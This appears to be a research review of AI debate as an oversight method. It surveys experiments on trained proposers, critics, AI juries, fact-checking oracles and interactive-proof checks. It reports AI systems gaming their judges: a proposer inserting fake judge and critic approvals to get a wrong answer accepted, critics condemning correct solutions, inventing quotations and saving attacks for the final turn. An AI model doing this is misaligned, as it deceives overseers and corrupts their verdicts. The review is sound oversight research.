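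One counterexample is enough to refute a program that is supposed to work on every list. The judge needs more information to correct a mistake about partial transfer. In the backup example, the judge may be able to confirm that the program writes its log entry at the start, but to correct the mistake fully, it also needs to know roughly what share of the backups that start go on to finish, or be able to check a debater's figure. An AI judge may know such background facts better than a layperson, but none of these experiments asked judges how strongly they thought a premise supported a conclusion.

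## Does training debaters to win make the judge easier to mislead?

Most experiments so far used debaters not trained to win. Training is a harder test of debate because it reinforces whatever persuades the judge. If one critique in a thousand uses a trick that always works, training can make that trick appear in nearly every critique, even if nobody anticipated it.

The debater's opponent is also trained, and may get better at exposing misleading arguments. Training debaters to win will make the judge more accurate if it improves honest arguments more than misleading ones, and less accurate if misleading arguments improve more. In that case, the model may also learn to give worse answers.

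### Early tests on stories the judge could not read

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by selecting their most convincing arguments, without training the debaters. They produced 20 debaters of different strengths by varying the underlying model, the number of arguments to choose from, and whether the debater revised its draft after criticism. More persuasive debaters gained a larger advantage from defending the right answer, so when a debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was more accurate if the debater was more persuasive.

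Selection had the opposite effect in consultancy. It helped consultants more with wrong answers than with right ones, and made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers, so they had more to gain when defending wrong ones. The judge may also explain part of the contrast, because Arnesen and colleagues point out that it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

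In these debates, being persuasive partly meant finding better evidence. Stronger debaters used more quotations that the software could verify. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. When they removed the quotations, the judge was less accurate.

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes how Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for either answer to questions about a hidden passage, without seeing each other's arguments. Reinforcement learning made the arguments more convincing, but stronger debaters had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy. The judge's accuracy did rise from 73.1% to 77.7% after its own training on correct answers.

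Arnesen and colleagues had more success with a small model, Llama3-8B. They trained it on pairs of speeches for the same side, teaching it to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in that side. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge did not change during this training, but its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training also made consultants more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

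After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The strategies the debaters learned also worked more reliably on a different judge, GPT-4o, than those the consultants learned. The consultants had probably adapted to quirks of the judge they trained with.

Replies contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 68% after reading a single consultant. One-turn debates, which left no chance to reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both answers, so the experiment provides little support for the view that lies lose when an opponent challenges them.

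### A critic that learned to condemn correct answers

In debates about mathematics, the judge usually has the same information as the debaters, so neither debater can win by finding a better quotation. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic. The proposer solved a competition problem, the critic attacked the solution, and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether the solution was correct. In a longer version, the proposer replied and the critic spoke again. Carro and colleagues cite this work as showing that debaters learn to hack the judge.

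The proposer's solutions became more accurate. With the small judge, they ended up more accurate than after training without a critic, but less accurate than after training on the true answers. However, the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the longer version, the judge's verdicts got sharply worse after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

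The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, for example by calling it incomplete or insufficient as a proof. In the longer version, it also learned to agree with the solution at first, leaving the proposer nothing to answer, and then attack it in the final turn. A stronger judge resisted for longer but showed the same trend. These results come from one set of training runs, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

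A debater who calls a correct solution incomplete may be exploiting partial transfer. A solution can skip a step and still reach the right answer, so a missing step is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. This explanation is an inference, because Wells and colleagues recorded the judge's verdicts but not how much weight the judge gave each criticism.

### How answers can improve while the judge gets worse

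Training reinforces the attempts that receive higher rewards than others. The proposer can therefore learn to solve problems even if the judge rejects most correct solutions, as long as the judge rejects wrong ones even more often. A misled judge doesn't necessarily lead to worse final answers, so researchers need to measure both the judge's errors and the quality of the answers.

Kenton and colleagues measure how well the judge tells right from wrong with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). They define reward hacking as a fall in this number during training:

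MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The table applies the formula to made-up verdicts on 70 right and 30 wrong solutions.

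| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Misled by the proposer | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Misled by the critic | 21 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 48% | 0.21 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls to about 0.2 both when the proposer misleads the judge into accepting too many wrong solutions and when the critic misleads it into rejecting too many right ones. The judge misled by the critic has the lowest accuracy, but it gives the proposer a stronger incentive to be right. It accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, so being right raises the proposer's chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points. With the judge misled by the proposer, being right raises that chance by only about 9 points.

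A critic can still ruin the quality of the answers. If it wins every debate, right and wrong solutions both earn no reward, so training no longer favours the right ones.

The MCC can also fall when nobody has hacked the judge, because it depends on the share of solutions that are right. If a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, its MCC is 0.69 when 70% of the solutions are right, but 0.56 when 90% are. The effect is small when that share changes by only a few points.

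### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The researchers used the true answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

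Without a critic, the proposer (the paper's "generator") soon learned to fool the judge, much as in Zhou's experiment with school mathematics. The proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

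A gain of 2 points is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They rightly consider the stability more important, because developers who don't have the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then.

#### What the proposer learned without an opponent

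The proposer's main trick was to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. Letters 1 to 9 arrive in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type some of the remaining letters before it arrives. The proposer assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch, and got 128. The proposer also made up remarks in which the critic found no flaws and the judge called the argument simple and correct, and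 the real judge accepted 128.

Such tricks may be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had trained on. The gap was smaller for the model trained to please the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar errors on all kinds of problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a debater could learn a judge's weaknesses from a few questions and exploit them on many others.

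#### What the critic learned

The proposer did not develop the same tricks when a critic was present, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic often found real errors. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and answered about 15.86, when the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic objected that this answer relied on a value that no positive numbers could produce, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed.

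The critic also learned to quibble about the wording of problems. By late in training it rarely conceded, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected one. But the judge could reject bad objections. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself, and the judge checked the steps and ruled for the proposer.

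### Why critiques had to be short

Debate training failed at first because the critic exploited the judge's preference for longer arguments. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Khan and colleagues had found the same preference for length in GPT-4-Turbo and had also limited debaters to 150 words per argument.

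The successful runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, and peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. The limits applied only to what the critic told the judge, so it could still reason privately at any length when looking for errors.

Word limits also restrict honest criticism. A critic with 150 words can name one wrong step but may not have room to explain a subtle error or show why the evidence supports a conclusion less strongly than it seems to. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless researchers restrict the debaters in some way.

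The critic also has the advantage of choosing its attack after reading the solution, while the proposer must write a solution that will withstand any attack. Kenton and colleagues see some benefit in this, because it pushes the proposer to write overwhelmingly convincing solutions. But if the critic can win by using capital letters and alleging a "catastrophic" flaw, there may be no solution convincing enough to withstand the attack.

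### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer fooled this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, but the critic learned to bluff the easily swayed judge by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem.

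Letting the proposer reply improved both the judge's MCC and the final accuracy. The proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. Adding a reply had no benefit with the normal judge.

In its replies, the proposer used capital letters and accusations against the critic as well as mathematics, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. This is some evidence that answering a bluff helps a judge who might otherwise believe it. But replying also gave the proposer the last word, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of answering the critic from the benefit of speaking last.

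Even a critic that knows the truth may struggle to convince the judge. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and trained the critic with the true answers. The critic learned fairly well to classify solutions as right or wrong. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind. This difficulty is a problem for any protocol that relies on an honest debater to correct the judge.

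### Selecting the best of many attempts

Instead of training debaters, Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, selected from many generated arguments, which takes fewer resources. For each of 28 questions, a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The researchers could then favour solutions that the judge rated highly, critiques that lowered those ratings, and replies that raised them again. Choosing the best of ten attempts instead of a random one imitates some of the pressure of training.

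Selecting solutions to please the judge made them more convincing but less often correct on programming problems. On visual puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on programs and formal proofs. Letting the proposer reply improved accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

Choosing stronger critiques made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy overall. It did help on some programming problems, when the stronger critiques included a specific case in which the program failed.

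One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network, starting from the centre. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critique contained the same result and no counterexample, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger critique put the correct number at 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

The formula and the critique are both wrong. The correct number is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first neighbour and then an average of four to reach the other. The judge rejected a wrong program because of a false calculation, and the same kind of calculation might have persuaded it to reject a correct program.

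### Why the studies differ

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Competition mathematics the model could mostly solve already | Harder competition mathematics | Programs, puzzles and formal proofs |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection from many attempts |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen3.6-35B |
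| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer if it could reply | Critic, or proposer if it could reply |
| Length of critiques | Up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words | One to three paragraphs |
| Effect on final answers | More accurate | More accurate, and stable | Usually more accurate with a critic |

Length limits probably explain much of the difference between the two training studies. When critiques had no word limit in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, the critic dominated, as it did in the study by Wells and colleagues. The judges' abilities probably mattered too. Harsh language swayed the small Llama judge sooner than a stronger one, and bluffs misled Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge.

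Task difficulty may also have affected what the critic learned. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why its reasoning was restricted. If only 10% of solutions are wrong, a critic that always has to attack can win most of its debates only by misleading the judge, whereas at 30% it has more real errors to find. Nobody has varied difficulty while keeping everything else the same, so this remains a guess.

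In the longer version of Wells and colleagues' debates, the critic had an advantage because it spoke last and could save its attack until the proposer could no longer answer. Kenton and colleagues' critic attacked only once, and in the version with a reply, the proposer could always respond. But these studies also differ in their models and word limits, so comparing them can't show how much the order of speaking matters.

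#### Does the critic need to train?

Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, also found that critics that adapt during training work better than fixed ones on factual writing and programming tasks. Arcadia Alignment's results point the other way, since selecting stronger critiques added little.

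Selection may be too weak to reveal the benefit of training the critic, because it only chooses among arguments the model already produces. A sample of ten arguments has about a 65% chance of including a trick that appears in one argument in ten, but only about a one in 100,000 chance of including a trick that appears in one in a million. Training can gradually make a rare trick more common until the model uses it on every question. A proposer trained against a fixed critic could therefore learn what that critic always misses, and selecting among answers to a single question wouldn't show this.

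### When rejecting correct answers matters

Kenton and colleagues want to keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they accept that the critic may lie. By this standard, Wells and colleagues' runs were partly successful, because the solutions improved although the judge became less reliable.

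The judge's mistakes matter more when someone bases a decision on the debate. If a critic persuades the judge to reject a correct warning that a bridge is unsafe, the mistake is as dangerous as accepting a false claim that the bridge is safe. Even in less serious cases, people have little reason to use debate if the judge rejects most correct answers.

Critics can also harm correct answers in methods that have no judge. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained a critic whose comments another model used to revise its answers. Depending on the reward, the critic either suggested changes too rarely or pushed for them so aggressively that it risked turning right answers into wrong ones. Improving its judgement of right answers made it worse at judging wrong ones, and vice versa.

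Allowing a critic to agree is not enough if it gets more reward for objecting. The untrained critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* caused few extra wrongful rejections where they helped the judge. But Kenton and colleagues' critic rarely conceded by the end of training.

Throwing away the critic's statements may not remove everything the model learned in training. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both roles, so the model that learned to solve problems honestly also learned to make spurious objections. They worry that rewarding bad behaviour in one setting can make a model misbehave more generally, and rewarding the critic's bluffs could have this effect. They left it to future work to test for effects on deception and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with people to win approval).

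## Can juries, further questions or checks protect the judge?

Word limits protect the judge by restraining the debaters. Developers can also strengthen the judging itself, for instance by replacing a single judge with a jury that decides by majority vote.

### When a jury helps

Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time and the judges make mistakes independently. A jury of three that decides by majority vote reaches the right verdict if all three are right, which happens 21.6% of the time (0.6³), or if exactly two are, which happens 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), for a total of about 65%. The same calculation gives 71% for seven judges and 98% for 101. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785.

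A jury's majority vote magnifies whichever way the judges lean. A misleading argument that fools 20% of judges fools a jury of seven only 3% of the time, but one that fools 60% of judges fools the jury 71% of the time.

The gain also disappears if the same arguments fool everyone. Suppose 40% of debates contain a misleading argument that fools every judge, and every judge is right in the rest. Each judge is still right 60% of the time, and so is a jury of any size. In a milder case, 30% of debates contain such an argument, and in the others each judge independently makes a mistake one time in seven. Each judge is again right 60% of the time. A jury of seven is right 69% of the time, and no jury can do better than 70%.

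A jury therefore corrects for individual jurors' lapses of attention and personal quirks, but not for a misleading argument that persuades most of them. Voudouris and colleagues' theoretical case for juries depends on finding jurors with different weaknesses.

### AI judges make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent AI judges are. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

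effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

As k grows, the result approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, so even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

The panel of nine models judged 72.0% of the pairs correctly, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

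This task comes closer to measuring transfer than most debate experiments do, because the models had to say whether accepting one sentence commits a reader to another. But nobody was trying to mislead the models, and they had only three possible answers, so the results don't show how much they overrate weak support.

Other tests without debaters gave similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from different companies share confident errors, but it compared them on only 46 questions. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated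 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

A jury of seven copies of the same model would share that model's biases. In the debates of Carro and colleagues, two small judges favored the argument that came first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct claim came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. Showing each order to half of the copies would largely cancel this bias, but Gemma would still do no better than guessing.

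### Panels of people and of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested juries in actual debates about little-known technologies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, based on group decisions for votes and for panels that had to agree, and on each judge's own answer for other discussions. A weighted vote gives more influence to more confident judges.

| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
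|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| 3 people, weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |
| 2–4 people, discussion | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| 1 person in discussion with 2 AI judges | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| 3 identical AI judges, majority vote | 50.5 | 53.8 | – |
| 7 identical AI judges, majority vote | 52.5 | 56.3 | – |
| 3 identical AI judges, weighted vote | 52.5 | 55.3 | – |
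| 7 identical AI judges, weighted vote | 63.1 | 62.1 | – |
| 3 identical AI judges, discussion | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| 7 identical AI judges, discussion | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| 3 identical AI judges who had to agree | 50.8 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| 3 mixed AI judges, discussion | 59.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| 7 mixed AI judges, discussion | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

#### Votes among people

Voting improved human judges' accuracy the most. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate but never met as a group. The groups' accuracy was about what Condorcet's theorem predicts. About 59% of individual judges were right after a debate, and the majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time.

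The 19-point gain overstates what voting adds. The people in these groups became about 13 points more accurate individually. Part of the difference comes from a lower starting point, because voting also magnified the mistakes they made before the debate. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the number of correct decisions only from 45 to 47 out of 72, so it may not have helped.

When most members of a group started with a false general belief about the technology, their weighted vote after the debate was still wrong more often than right. It was right 44% of the time, up from 19%, compared with 86% after the debate for groups where most members started with a true belief.

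#### Discussion among people

People who talked for three to ten minutes after the debate did not become more accurate. Of 127 people, six moved to the right answer and seven moved away from it. Average confidence still rose from 66% to 71%. People who talked with two AI models, each arguing for one of the claims, improved in accuracy by three points, which could easily be chance.

#### Discussion among AI judges

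Carro and colleagues told each AI judge to hold either a true or a false general belief. Judges with the true belief had a majority of one in some panels, and judges with the false belief did in others. The identical panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels drew on five models, and their judges also had different demographic descriptions.

Only the mixed panels of seven judges clearly benefited from discussion, which raised their accuracy by 6 points. The debate beforehand had lowered it by 3 points, so they finished 3 points above where they started. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference to final accuracy for any kind of panel.

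Identical judges who had to agree became less accurate, mainly because panels with a correct majority fell from 93% to 82%. Much of this fall may come from deadlock, which makes it weaker evidence of harmful persuasion. There were 19 fewer correct decisions, but Carro and colleagues counted as wrong the panels that never agreed, of which there were about 16. A developer could refer deadlocks to a person, which would be safer than accepting a wrong answer.

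The judges tended to conform. In identical panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time during an open discussion, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%.

Conformity would be useful if wrong minorities gave way more than correct ones. The table shows how often judges in the minority switched sides.

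| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Wrong minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 identical judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 identical judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

On identical panels, correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones, even though they had been more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may be more persuasive in such discussions, which would challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But they also note that judges may have committed more strongly to the false belief. The difference between correct and wrong minorities isn't statistically significant in three-judge panels. All these judges were also following instructions about what to believe.

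The mixed panels may have benefited from the particular models they included rather than from diversity. Two of those models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, had dropped assigned false beliefs more readily than Claude Sonnet 4 when judging alone. Adding such judges could improve a discussion even if the added judges were all the same model. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting by mixed panels, so a simple vote might have worked as well as discussion.

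### Letting the judge look things up

A jury that has heard only the debaters can't expose a shared error about facts neither side mentioned. Further questions might help, although Khan and colleagues found that letting judges question the debaters made no difference. Cross-examination can make a debater commit to a definition, but the judge still depends on what the debaters say, so an independent source seems safer.

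A 2026 experiment tested this with debates about three invented worlds. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B had a page-length description of a world and argued about questions such as whether a blockade had strengthened a country's economy. The judge could not see the description, but could ask an oracle, another copy of the same model, whether the text supported an assertion. The oracle could answer yes, no or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, by the number of questions the judge could ask.

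| Judge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

Judges were fooled more often when they could ask a few questions than when they could ask none. Each figure for up to five questions covers 318 debates, so the larger judge's rise from about 6 dishonest wins to 30 is unlikely to be chance. The rise for the smaller judge is less certain. The perfect score with 20 questions comes from only 39 debates, and a judge who is fooled 5% of the time would still have about a one in seven chance of making no mistakes in that many.

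Some debates were judged wrongly only after the judge asked questions. One of the two main problems in their transcripts is that the oracle appeared to contradict a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. This happened in about 60% of the larger judge's cases. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, but the oracle answered "no" instead of "not addressed". A better oracle might remove most of these mistakes.

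The second problem would remain even with a perfect oracle. In about 80% of its cases, the smaller judge confirmed that an irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater was true, then concluded that this debater had the better argument.

Checking a premise in this way can make partial transfer more misleading. In the backup example, the judge who took the log entry as proof ended at 93%, when 66% was warranted. If this judge checks the log and finds the entry, acceptance of the premise rises from 90% to 100%, and the judge becomes certain that the backup succeeded. The warranted figure is only 70%. The excess grows from 27 points to 30 because the check confirmed the part of the argument that was already sound.

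Fact-checking stops invented quotations and false premises if the judge picks the right statement to check. When a premise is true but too weak to establish the conclusion, the judge has to ask whether the conclusion follows from it, for example whether the log would have the same entry if the backup had failed. The oracle could only check whether the text supported an assertion, so it could have helped with that question only if the text contained the answer.

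### Accepting only what passes a check

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a stricter rule, in which a persuasive argument counts for nothing by itself. A user reviews one claim from one AI system, with no opponent. The user accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails or the time for checking runs out.

The running example is a conference schedule that an AI system says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every condition the schedule must meet, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, and then checks randomly chosen conditions against fixed records. The AI system may explain, reassure and use technical language, but it can't influence which conditions the organiser checks.

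The protocol needs two numbers. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check if the user carries it out properly, and let c be the lowest chance that the user does so. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by the probability that a false claim would pass that check. If the user accepts only when the evidence reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 1 in 20, whatever the AI system does.

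Suppose any false claim of a certain kind would fail at least a quarter of the possible checks, so q is 0.75, and the user checks properly 99% of the time. Then each passed check multiplies the evidence by about 1.33, and 11 checks are enough. A true claim passes all 11 checks at least 89% of the time if the AI system always supplies the right records.

Random checking works much worse when a long list may contain only one fault. If a schedule has 100 requirements and only one fails, a random check lands on it 1% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates that if the user checks properly 90% of the time, more than 300 checks must pass before the schedule is accepted. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and catch the fault about 99% of the time, if the user's mistakes are independent. As in the debate protocols that require stable arguments,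 random checking saves work only when a false claim must fail in many places.

The user may also want to pursue something suspicious in the conversation. The protocol allows this if each round keeps a fixed chance of a random check, so that the AI system can't steer every question towards its strongest points. But each passed check then counts for less. In the example with 11 checks, making only half of them random would raise the number needed to about 23.

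This rule stops an argument from being accepted because of its jargon, false confidence or length. It doesn't stop an argument that lists the wrong requirements, such as one that gives a log entry as the only requirement for a successful backup. An AI system could also present accurate records so confusingly that the user compares them wrongly, and the guarantee holds only if c allows for such mistakes.

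Nobody has tested the full protocol with people. The paper reports simulations in which one AI model questions another, but the questioner had no prescribed checks to follow and no set threshold for accepting an answer. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the right answers to 198 graduate-level science questions but had instructions to defend wrong ones. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. It accepted 9.1% when Sonnet also knew that its questioner was a smaller model, but that difference could be due to chance.

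Haiku was easier to mislead on harder questions, even though Sonnet was not told to deceive it. On a difficult set of exam questions, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged, but only 25% of its right ones. Questioning an expert therefore gave little protection where Haiku probably lacked the knowledge to judge the replies.

### Letting the two AI systems settle it

Another way to protect a weak judge is to give it less to decide. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, paired models that had independently given different answers to a question. The models looked for the premise, step or subquestion their disagreement depended on, and each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. They repeated this until they agreed or reached five turns. A weaker judge then read the exchange and gave a final answer.

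The experiment covered 620 disagreements over expert-level questions, with one model right in each. Averaged over the test conditions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% after a debate. Judges given two independent arguments, with no exchange between the models, were right 57.0% of the time, so debate did worse than no interaction.

Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, which makes the new method look less impressive. But the new method also beat debate in a rebalanced sample where each model was right about half the time, averaging roughly 59% to debate's 42%, so its advantage over debate doesn't come only from one model being stronger.

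Only the weakest judges benefited from the change. In a comparison with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts, they gained about 6 points over debate, while stronger judges lost about 3 or 4. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can learn from the conflict in a debate. The expert models also agreed in at least 96% of cases, which left the judge little to decide. As judge, GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases.

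The danger is an "agreement trap", in which both models settle on the wrong answer. Judging from the published figures, this happened in more than a third of the disagreements. Some models switched answers too easily. GPT-4o switched from the right answer to the wrong one at about 86% of the turns when it held the right answer, and from wrong to right at about 87% of the turns when it held the wrong one. It seems to have deferred to the other model regardless of which was right. Kimi K2 Thinking was more discriminating, switching from right to wrong at 27% of such turns and from wrong to right at 48%.

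When models resolve their disagreement, one expert can catch another's honest mistakes that a weak judge would miss. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason reliably and follow their instructions. They say that this method and debate are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but their figures suggest that this method could be more vulnerable. A dishonest model would only have to hold out until a partner like GPT-4o gave in, and the judge would then almost certainly accept the agreed answer. In a debate with assigned sides, the honest debater can't switch answers, so the judge still hears an argument for the right one.
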